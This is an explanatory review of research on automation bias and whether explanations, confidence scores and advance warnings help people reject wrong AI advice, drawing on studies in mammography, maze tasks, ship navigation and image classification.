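# Do explanations protect people from following wrong AI advice?

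## What automation-induced performance loss is and how protection is measured

A decision aid recommends an answer or an action to a person who makes the final decision. Such aids have improved decisions in medicine, finance, aviation and defence. But every aid is sometimes wrong, and in these error cases people often do worse with it than they would have done alone. This gap is the automation-induced performance loss. People often propose reducing it by explaining the advice, so that users can tell when to ignore it.

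In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far wrong advice can mislead trained people. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for every image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

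| Readers | Number | Average time spent reading mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed about equally well when the suggestions were correct, but their performance differed when the suggestions were wrong. Even radiologists with a decade of mammography experience got fewer than half of those cases right. Dratsch and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, which they define as people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems.

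It is tempting to read the last column of the table as the loss, but it isn't quite that. As Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes among the study's limitations, the radiologists never read without the AI. The fall therefore compares wrong advice with right advice. The loss compares wrong advice with no advice:

automation-induced loss = accuracy without the aid − accuracy with the aid, both on error cases

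The readers would have misread some of the 12 mammograms even without the wrong suggestions, and they probably got some of the others right only because the suggestion helped. If the two sets of images were equally hard, the fall in accuracy overstates the loss by however much the right suggestions helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an aid with 12 errors in 40 cases is far worse than any in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't think it shows how much harm that advice does in routine screening.

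### Errors of commission and errors of omission

People make an error of commission when they follow an automated aid's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) applies the distinction to mammography, where commission means diagnosing a malignancy in a normal image and omission means reading a malignant image as normal.

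Two later experiments included the unaided readings that the 2023 study lacked, so the loss can be estimated from them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one by a University of Nottingham team, published in July 2026. Ten readers read 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool had not marked the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the tool, a loss of 32 percentage points from omission.

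The same experiment produced an odd result for errors of commission. In another 14 cases, the tool marked something suspicious in a normal breast. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it, so the performance loss was negative. This result should probably be treated with caution, because readers always read the cases without the tool first and the researchers had put many difficult cases in the test set.

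False alarms did worsen performance in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone and 7 of 30 with the AI, a drop of 40 percentage points. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The loss from an aid therefore depends on who is reading and on whether the aid raised a false alarm or marked nothing, and a single figure can hide these differences.

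### Three things that go by the name of explanation

Sánchez calls explainable AI the usual technical response to opaque systems. The hope is that clinicians who can check a system's reasoning will catch its errors. But researchers have tested quite different kinds of information under that name, and it would be a mistake to pool them without checking what each study tested.

One kind is advance notice of how often the aid fails or, more usefully, in what circumstances. This notice can give little detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission with advice from a program called the Recommender. The instructions described the program as highly reliable but not perfect, which warned students to expect errors without indicating where to look for them.

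Another kind of explanation gives a reason for each recommendation. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term transparency for displaying what an aid is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. In the same vehicle task, the high-transparency display added bar graphs showing how the Recommender had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every environmental factor, such as rain, used in the calculation. If the program had left out a relevant factor, that factor's symbol was missing, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. This comparison takes time and effort, though, which a person may not be willing to spend.

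A confidence score is the aid's estimate of how likely its advice is to be right, and it gives the user nothing to check. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied confidence separately from transparency by labelling each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They separated the two because confidence reflects the aid's statistical uncertainty and does not show how the aid works.

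The mammography experiment shows why the distinction matters. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the interface already included a heatmap of the supposed image analysis, which is a sort of case-by-case explanation. The radiologists still followed wrong suggestions. Since every reader had the heatmap, nobody can say whether they would have done even worse without it. The safeguards Dratsch proposes in the release include showing confidence levels and teaching users how the system reasons, which would need to be tested separately.

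The question has some practical importance under European law. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limitations and interpret its output correctly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of that duty to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI within regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices. The law leaves open the empirical question of whether awareness, knowledge of limitations or help with interpretation makes people better at rejecting wrong output.

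### Hits, correct rejections and the two ways to change them

In the simplest experiments, the person either accepts or rejects each recommendation. The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate, C, is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The human-factors literature calls these misuse and disuse.

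What an explanation contributes on error cases is its protective effect:

protective effect = accuracy with an explained aid − accuracy with an unexplained aid, both on error cases

When there are only two possible answers, accuracy on error cases equals C, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer chooses the right one. With more than two answers, C is an upper limit on that accuracy, because a radiologist, for example, can reject a wrong BI-RADS category and still choose another wrong one.

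A rise in C can come about in two quite different ways. People may have become better at telling good advice from bad, or they may simply have become more suspicious of all of it. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, a model that psychologists developed for perception. The model supposes that each recommendation leaves a person with a noisy impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right advice run higher on average than impressions of wrong advice, but the two ranges overlap. The person sets a cut-off and accepts whatever falls above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written c, describes where the cut-off sits. With F for the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (so F = 1 − C), the formulas are:

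d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0, which means they cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about −1. A negative c means that a person leans towards accepting advice, whatever its quality.

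Two technical details confuse readers who compare papers. First, the function z is infinite at 0 and 1, which is a problem because an experiment with few error cases will often include someone who accepts all of them or none. The usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so a person who accepts none of 12 wrong recommendations gets an F of 0.5/13, or about 4%. Second, labels differ between papers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same model to checking AI-assisted work, counts a corrected error as a "hit", the reverse of the usage here. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.

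In the model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a lean towards agreeing with the AI (a negative c) improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt them when the person is more accurate. The 2026 paper on checking AI-assisted work defines over-reliance as a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory as a framework for judging whether human overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

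### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Many experiments report only how often people were right across all cases. In a two-answer task that figure is easy to take apart. Call the aid's reliability r, the share of cases on which its advice is right. On those cases the person is right by accepting, which contributes rH. On the remaining cases the person is right by rejecting, which contributes (1 − r)C. So:

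overall accuracy = rH + (1 − r)C

When an aid is right 80% of the time, one extra point of H raises overall accuracy as much as four extra points of C. When the aid is right 95% of the time, one point of H counts as much as nineteen points of C. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of whether users catch the aid's errors as the aid gets more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that on error cases people score 80% alone, 50% with an unexplained aid and 60% with an explained one. The automation-induced loss is 80 − 50 = 30 points. The protective effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points, so the explanation recovers a third of the loss, and people still score 20 points lower than they would alone. Now suppose the aid is right on 80% of cases, and compare this explanation with two other hypothetical ones. The first is reassuring and makes people readier to accept right advice without helping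 them spot errors. The second is a general warning that makes people wary of all advice.

| Invented condition | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| Unexplained aid | 95% | 50% | 86% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Explanation that exposes some errors | 95% | 60% | 88% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Explanation that reassures | 98% | 50% | 88.4% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
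| General warning | 85% | 70% | 82% | 1.56 | −0.26 |

The reassuring explanation produces the highest overall accuracy and the highest d′, even though people catch exactly as many errors with it as with no explanation. d′ measures how well people separate right advice from wrong, so it can rise solely because they accept more of the right advice. The warning has the largest protective effect in the table, 20 points, but it slightly lowers d′ and reduces overall accuracy because people also reject more good advice. Experiments therefore need to report H and C separately so that readers can distinguish protection from reassurance or blanket distrust.

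Real data can look much like the reassuring row. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a more transparent display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 but had no overall effect on correct rejections. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the higher hit rate alone would raise overall accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe the same pattern in two of their group's earlier experiments, where transparency improved sensitivity mostly because participants accepted more correct advice.

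## Theories of why an explanation should or should not protect

Four accounts of how people use explanations differ on when an explanation will protect them from wrong advice. People may check advice only when checking is worth the effort, or they may stop looking at explanations from an AI that is usually right. Explanations might persuade people regardless of their content, or teach people how the AI works so they can tell when it will fail.

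### Checking advice takes effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) borrow a model from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the benefit of a right answer against the time and mental effort of reaching it. Accepting the AI's advice takes almost no time or effort. The alternatives are to solve the task alone or to check the advice, perhaps using an explanation. In this model, overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one, and it should change when the benefit of a right answer or the time and effort required changes.

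Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let p be the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, V the extra value of a right answer over a wrong one, and k the verification cost. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth doing when:

pV > k

Without an explanation, the only way to check is often to solve the task, which costs k(solve). An explanation may offer another way, at a cost of k(explanation). It then changes what the person does only when:

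k(explanation) < pV < k(solve)

An explanation should protect people only when the task is hard enough that they would miss the error on their own and the explanation is easy enough for them to use. Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is more reliable, because its advice is less likely to be wrong. Later control-task experiments are relevant to this point.

### The five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model on 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

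| Study | Participants | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares), and a highlighted path or no explanation | Without explanations, overreliance rose from small to medium mazes. Highlights reduced it only in large mazes. |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | A highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | Overreliance was lower with highlights in medium and large mazes. Written directions did no better or worse than no explanation. |
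| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the path made the mistake, in large mazes | Overreliance was lowest, at 0%, when the path changed colour at the wall. |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, and highlights or no explanation, in large mazes | The larger bonus and the highlights each reduced overreliance. |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to have an explanation | People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. |

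Most of this fits the inequality. Small mazes are easy to solve, so highlights add little, and written directions are so tedious to trace that people might as well solve the maze themselves. The researchers had also predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest the medium mazes were not hard enough.

The bonus result is better evidence for the general model than for the claim that explanations protect people. If an aid is wrong a fifth of the time, checking it is worth up to 10 cents when a correct maze pays 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it pays 1 cent. As the model predicts, people overrelied less when more money was at stake. The reported analysis did not test whether the larger bonus also made the highlights more protective, which would be consistent with the inequality but does not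 follow from it.

The 0% figure comes from an exploratory study in which only 15 people saw the colour change, and each would have received about three wrong suggestions. It still suggests that people seldom follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

The highlights lay on top of the maze, where participants were already looking, while the written directions sat beside it, so the advantage of highlights could come partly from where people looked and not only from the effort of checking. The team had also begun two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted, but stopped both early because the expected effects did not appear to be large. They suggest that the "hard" version, with five paragraphs, was almost as easy to skim as the version with one. That is plausible, and many participants did describe skimming, but the supporting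 evidence still comes from a task chosen after another had failed to show the effect.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. An accurate account of the AI's reasoning may be useful for debugging the system without helping the user judge a particular answer.

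They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which are proposed solutions that anyone can check quickly even when finding them is slow. Examples include a path through a maze and a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. By contrast, an AI might wrongly call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic thought the film was terrible.

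Verification can also work in only one direction. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a valid path proves that it has one, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld add that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may reject a good answer. An explanation that exposes faulty reasoning could therefore raise the correct rejection rate and lower the hit rate.

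To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also used overall performance, which doesn't show how people did when the AI was wrong.

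### How the effort and verification arguments have fared

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the reverse of the maze result. They asked 200 people to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy. The effect disappeared as decisions became harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance for the hardest ones.

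Difficulty means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes more work than a small one but still has one clear answer. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, and Zhang and colleagues called a decision hard when people working without the AI disagreed. Highlighting words can't settle whether an ambiguous biography describes a physician or a surgeon. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, because people could use the highlights only when they already had a good idea of the answer.

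The benefit on easy decisions is harder to explain with the inequality. If people can easily find the answer themselves, an explanation should not help, and Zhang and colleagues expected no effect there. A silly highlight may have made people suspect the advice, which would raise p and prompt them to check. An explanation could then protect people even if it doesn't make checking take less effort.

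The results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) also complicate the cost-benefit theory. People looked for shortest paths through networks or corrected short texts, and partial explanations reduced their overreliance on incorrect suggestions, even though a partial explanation leaves the user with more work than a full one. Having to complete the work themselves may have kept people thinking. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the theory can explain why explanations don't always help but is too limited to apply to human-AI work in general.

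Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) challenge Fok and Weld most directly. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, they prove that an ideal reasoner who has the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the same information, because it adds nothing new. If such an explanation helps people, it must therefore do so by helping them use information they already have.

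Guo and colleagues conclude that verifiability is the wrong general test. An explanation can help without revealing the right answer, for example by showing that the AI is unreliable, which leads people to use their own knowledge. This is a fair objection to the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim, but Fok and Weld accept that a user should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer by highlighting something outside the lung. The proof is also consistent with the maze results, since an ideal reasoner would see the way out at once and the highlights only save ordinary people the work of finding it.

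Researchers now also try to measure verifiability. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models read other models' justifications and judge whether the answers were correct. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy or hard to judge without the justification, so a rater that accepts every answer scores no better than chance. More accurate models tended to produce less verifiable justifications, and the decline was mostly in justifications for wrong answers.

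Making justifications simpler to read did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic problems it lowered the score for all three models tested. Adding outside information helped. Comparing several solutions improved verifiability in mathematics, and checking each claim with a stronger model improved it for factual questions. These results support Fok and Weld's emphasis on content, but they are weaker evidence against the effort account, because AI raters don't get bored or skip steps as people do. The human part of the study had only 19 students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them.

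Explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself are still hard to find. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing them, and added, "Maybe we need to build some." Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), instead want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against known outcomes. This could reduce errors but wouldn't help a user recognise the ones that remain.

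### People may not read the explanation

Human-factors research on attention gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that people look at the explanation and then decide whether to use it. Operators who monitor many displays can't watch all of them, so they look most often where they expect useful information. In one well-known model, SEEV, attention depends on how noticeable a display is (salience), how much work it takes to look at it (effort), how often something there changes (expectancy) and how much it matters (value).

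On this theory, people who use a decision aid learn how often its explanations are worth reading. If the aid is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 explanations accompany advice that people could safely have accepted without reading them. People who stop reading the explanations save a lot of time and seldom suffer for it, but they miss the warning when the advice is wrong.

The attention account is close to the cost-benefit model but differs in when people decide whether to check an explanation. Participants in the maze studies could see how easy the highlighted path was to follow, whereas in the attention account, whether people look at all depends on a habit formed over many correct recommendations. They may therefore skip even an explanation that takes a second to check. On this account, people should start reading again after they notice an error, or if the display attracts their attention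 when something is wrong.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) offer some support in *To Trust or to Think*, arguing that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead follow general rules about when to trust the AI. In their experiment with 199 participants, three designs that compelled people to engage with the explanations reduced overreliance compared with simply displaying them. One design made people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs also made people less willing to accept correct advice.

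Skipping the explanation may be sensible. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and has an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, that person does best to follow the aid, even though this will occasionally produce an error that counts as overreliance.

### Explanations may persuade whatever they contain

People might also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the aid is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier when the request included the empty reason "because I have to make copies". They also cite a study of a recommender system in which uninformative explanations increased trust nearly as much as real ones.

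If this is how explanations work, they should make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. H would rise and C would fall, while sensitivity would stay about the same and bias would move towards acceptance. Overall accuracy could still improve if the aid was better at the task than its users. That would fit the pattern that *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes in earlier studies, where explanations improved results only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best human-AI team.

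Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an older experiment gives a more direct indication of persuasion. People had to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights give people no reason to believe the AI, so persuasion plausibly explains much of the gain. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how many more wrong recommendations people accepted.

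Language models' explanations may have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants were worse at detecting AI errors when they had a language model's explanations. They didn't trust these explanations more than the source PDF, but having them seemed to increase their trust in the AI that produced the answers. The paper links the result to complacency, since people who delegate more of a task pay less attention to it. The result therefore also fits the attention account. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes the problem worse by giving wrong answers more convincing justifications. Of the wrong arithmetic answers that raters missed without justifications, they caught 72% with one model's justifications before such training and 60% after it.

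The maze studies are evidence against the theory that explanations increase overreliance by persuading people. Written directions looked like an explanation and were hard to check, so the theory predicts more overreliance with them than with no explanation, but the studies found no increase. However, the researchers had deliberately removed cues that might affect trust, such as a name for the AI or a figure for its accuracy, which may have limited how persuasive the directions could be.

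### Explanations may teach people when the aid fails

A more hopeful account is that explanations help people build an accurate picture of the aid. In human-factors research it usually takes the form of the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, which divides what a system should display into three levels:

1. **Goals:** what the system is trying to do and what it is doing now.
2. **Reasons:** why it chose this action, including the factors and constraints it considered.
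3. **Projected outcomes:** what it expects to happen next and how uncertain it is.

In the vehicle task described earlier, the recommended vehicle belongs to the level of goals and actions, and the bar graphs that explain its score to the level of reasons. A forecast of when the vehicle would arrive would be a projected outcome. In theory, an operator with all three can understand the system's behaviour and anticipate what it will do.

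The main claim about error cases is that people can learn to predict failures. Fok and Weld give the example of automatic exposure on a camera. It usually works but can go wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there, without needing to inspect the camera's calculation for every picture. This knowledge should build up with practice and continue to protect people after the explanations are gone.

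How well people learn an AI's rule from its explanations depends on whether the explanations are correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations of varying correctness to try to learn how an AI sorted items into two classes. 14 people could state the AI's rule when the explanations were 100% correct and 17 could at 85%, compared with only 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%.

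But people who can predict what an AI will do may still not know when it will be wrong. A doctor might know that an AI relies heavily on a patient's age without knowing for which patients age is misleading. To predict the AI's mistakes, people need some knowledge of the task or feedback on those mistakes. The transparency model describes what to display, but displaying it doesn't guarantee that people will learn when the AI is wrong.

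### What each account predicts for different errors

An error is visible if the explanation contains evidence of it, such as a path that goes through a wall, and hidden if the explanation looks sound or leaves out the fault. "Plausible" and "absurd" describe the advice itself, so the categories can overlap when plausible advice comes with a visibly faulty explanation. The table gives the protective effect that follows from each account.

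| Account | Visible error | Hidden error | Plausible error | Absurd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification cost | Protects if checking the explanation is worthwhile and solving the task is not | No protection, and possible harm if people take a sound-looking explanation as a completed check | Protects only if the explanation makes the fault cheap to find | Little effect, because people can reject the advice without help |
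| Attention | Little protection with a reliable aid, unless the display attracts attention | No effect if people don't read it | Little protection, because nothing prompts people to look | Possible protection, because surprising advice makes people look |
| Persuasion | Harm, because any explanation increases acceptance | Harm | Probably the most harm, because people are unsure and easily swayed | Less harm, because people's own knowledge is a stronger guide |
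| Understanding | Protects, and more so with practice | Protects only if people have learned the conditions in which the aid fails | Protects if the error fits a familiar pattern of failure | Little effect, because people would reject the advice anyway |

The theories disagree most clearly about what happens when a reliable aid makes a mistake that is easy to see. The verification-cost account predicts that an explanation will protect people if the stakes are high enough. The attention account predicts that most people will miss the mistake, and the persuasion account predicts that people will follow wrong advice more often than they would without an explanation. Moving the same explanation from the edge of the screen to where people are already looking would help distinguish the verification-cost account from the attention account.

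Hidden errors provide less decisive evidence. People could accept them after a careful check or simply because an explanation was present, and counting wrong answers can't distinguish the two. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in a paper on how people combine their own intuition with an AI's advice and explanations, criticize earlier studies for typically measuring decisions and neglecting how people reached them. Recording where people look and how long they spend checking would help. Researchers could also test an explanation with no useful content, which should change acceptance only if the presence of an explanation persuades people.

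A different experiment could test whether explanations teach people when an aid fails. Researchers could give people explanations for long enough to learn this, then remove the explanations and test people on new errors of the same kind. Some protection should remain if people had learned where the aid goes wrong, but none if they had only been using the explanations to check each answer.

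## Control-task experiments that tell users in advance where the aid fails

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that tested whether it helps to tell people beforehand where an AI aid fails. In a dynamic control task, the situation keeps changing while the person works, so there is little time to study each recommendation. Before starting, one group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, and so where it could make mistakes, while another group used the AI without this information. The second experiment made the task more demanding and added a group who worked without AI.

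People who knew about the weakness performed better than those who didn't, and their advantage was largest when the AI was wrong. Rieger and colleagues call the informed group's system "explainable AI", but these users received a description of a weakness and no reasons for individual recommendations, so the result is evidence only for warning users in advance.

Telling people in advance where the AI fails made no difference to their trust once they had used it. This matters to designers who worry that admitting a weakness will put users off. In the second experiment, people generally did better with AI support than without it, but they may still have done worse with it on the cases the AI got wrong.

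### Why a specific notice should help more than a general one

In the cost-benefit model, checking advice is worthwhile when pV > k, where p is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. A specific notice might work by changing p from one case to the next.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases, a right answer earns four points and each check uses up one. Checking is then worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 25%, so someone who knows only the overall error rate never checks. Now suppose a fifth of cases are foggy and all the errors happen in fog. The aid is wrong in half of the foggy cases and in none of the others. Someone who knows this will check in fog and accept the advice the rest of the time, and will catch every error if checking works.

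A general warning can't help people choose which cases to check. If it raises a person's estimate of the aid's error rate from 10% to 15%, their behavior doesn't change. If it raises the estimate to 30%, they check everything, including the 90% of cases where the aid is right. In signal detection terms, a notice of where the aid fails should make people better at telling right advice from wrong (higher sensitivity, d′), while a general warning should mostly make them less willing to accept any advice (a shift in bias, c).

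Advance notice also needs to be read only once, whereas people may stop reading explanations that accompany every recommendation if the aid is usually right. They must still remember the notice and recognise the condition it describes when it arises. Consistent with this reasoning, Rieger and colleagues suggest that knowing the weakness helped people decide where to direct their effort.

### Explaining what a ship-navigation aid considers

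Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people a different kind of advance information, about what the aid took into account. In the first of two experiments, 72 psychology students steered a ship to avoid a collision, with advice from an aid called Caskade. They had learned a navigation rule that favoured turning right and passing behind the other ship. Caskade sometimes recommended turning left anyway, because it also took safety and efficiency into account. The students knew that it used all three factors and that it was reliable but not perfect. Of its 32 recommendations to turn, 4 were wrong (87.5% reliability).

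The students followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier study from the same line of research. The comparison doesn't show that the explanation caused the whole 17-point difference, because Pharmer and colleagues did not randomly assign students to an explained or unexplained aid, and they changed more than the instructions. The earlier aid ignored the navigation rule, whereas in the new study the rule counted in both the aid's calculations and the students' scores.

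The students also followed only 72% of the right recommendations, compared with 68% of the wrong ones. That is a d′ of about 0.1, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Users can know what an aid takes into account without knowing where it fails. For example, a student who knows that Caskade has taken the rule into account has a reason to accept a surprising left turn, but can't tell from this whether Caskade has the distances wrong.

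Pharmer and colleagues argue that the explanation made students more willing to accept advice that broke the rule. But their paper gives two sets of figures for the earlier study. In one place, people followed 48% of left-turn recommendations and 66% of turn recommendations overall, and in another, 63% and 71%. The figures in the new study were 61% and 72%, so the explanation may have made a substantial difference or almost none.

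The second experiment did use random assignment, and only half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. This time the aid was right on 75% of its turn recommendations.

| Difficulty | Turn recommendations | Displayed confidence | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 0% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 27% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 41% |

Confidence scores showed no sign of protecting students from wrong recommendations. Students who saw the scores followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't. This difference of about 9 points could easily have arisen by chance (p = .27), but the experiment was too small to show that the scores were harmless.

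The scores may have been too similar across cases to be useful. The aid's accuracy fell from 100% on easy cases to 59% on hard ones, but its stated confidence fell by only about 10 points. Students also followed less advice on hard cases than on easy ones whether or not they saw the scores. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from the feedback after every case that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, in which case the scores added little to what they already knew.

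This task is also hard to use for studying protection, because the correct rejection rate is a poor guide to how well students in the second experiment avoided collisions. When they rejected wrong advice, they passed the other ship at an average distance of about 21 pixels, which is much less safe than the 56 to 58 pixels when they followed it. A recommendation counted as wrong if the opposite turn scored better on safety, efficiency and the navigation rule combined, so rejecting it did not guarantee a safer course.

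### General warnings about AI errors

Outside control tasks, researchers have tested general warnings that an AI can be wrong, with no indication of when. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that people copied an AI's systematic mistake and kept making it after the advice stopped. Their *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments that tested whether a warning would prevent this.

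Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictional disease according to which colour was more common. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis. It was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they were wrong on the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

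| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with AI advice | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
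| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made fewer errors than people who were told nothing about its accuracy, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy rate, but the group told the error rate did not differ reliably from the group told the equivalent accuracy rate.

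The people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimates of it afterwards. On average, they thought the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They still made the most errors, so knowing roughly how often an aid fails doesn't necessarily protect people from following its wrong advice.

The second and third experiments tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and could be biased. It reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, and the 3-point reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The third experiment also included people who never had AI advice. Their error rate was 4%, compared with 35% for people who had AI advice without the warning, so the automation-induced loss was 31 points. With the warning the loss was 28 points, so the warning recovered at most about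 a tenth of it.

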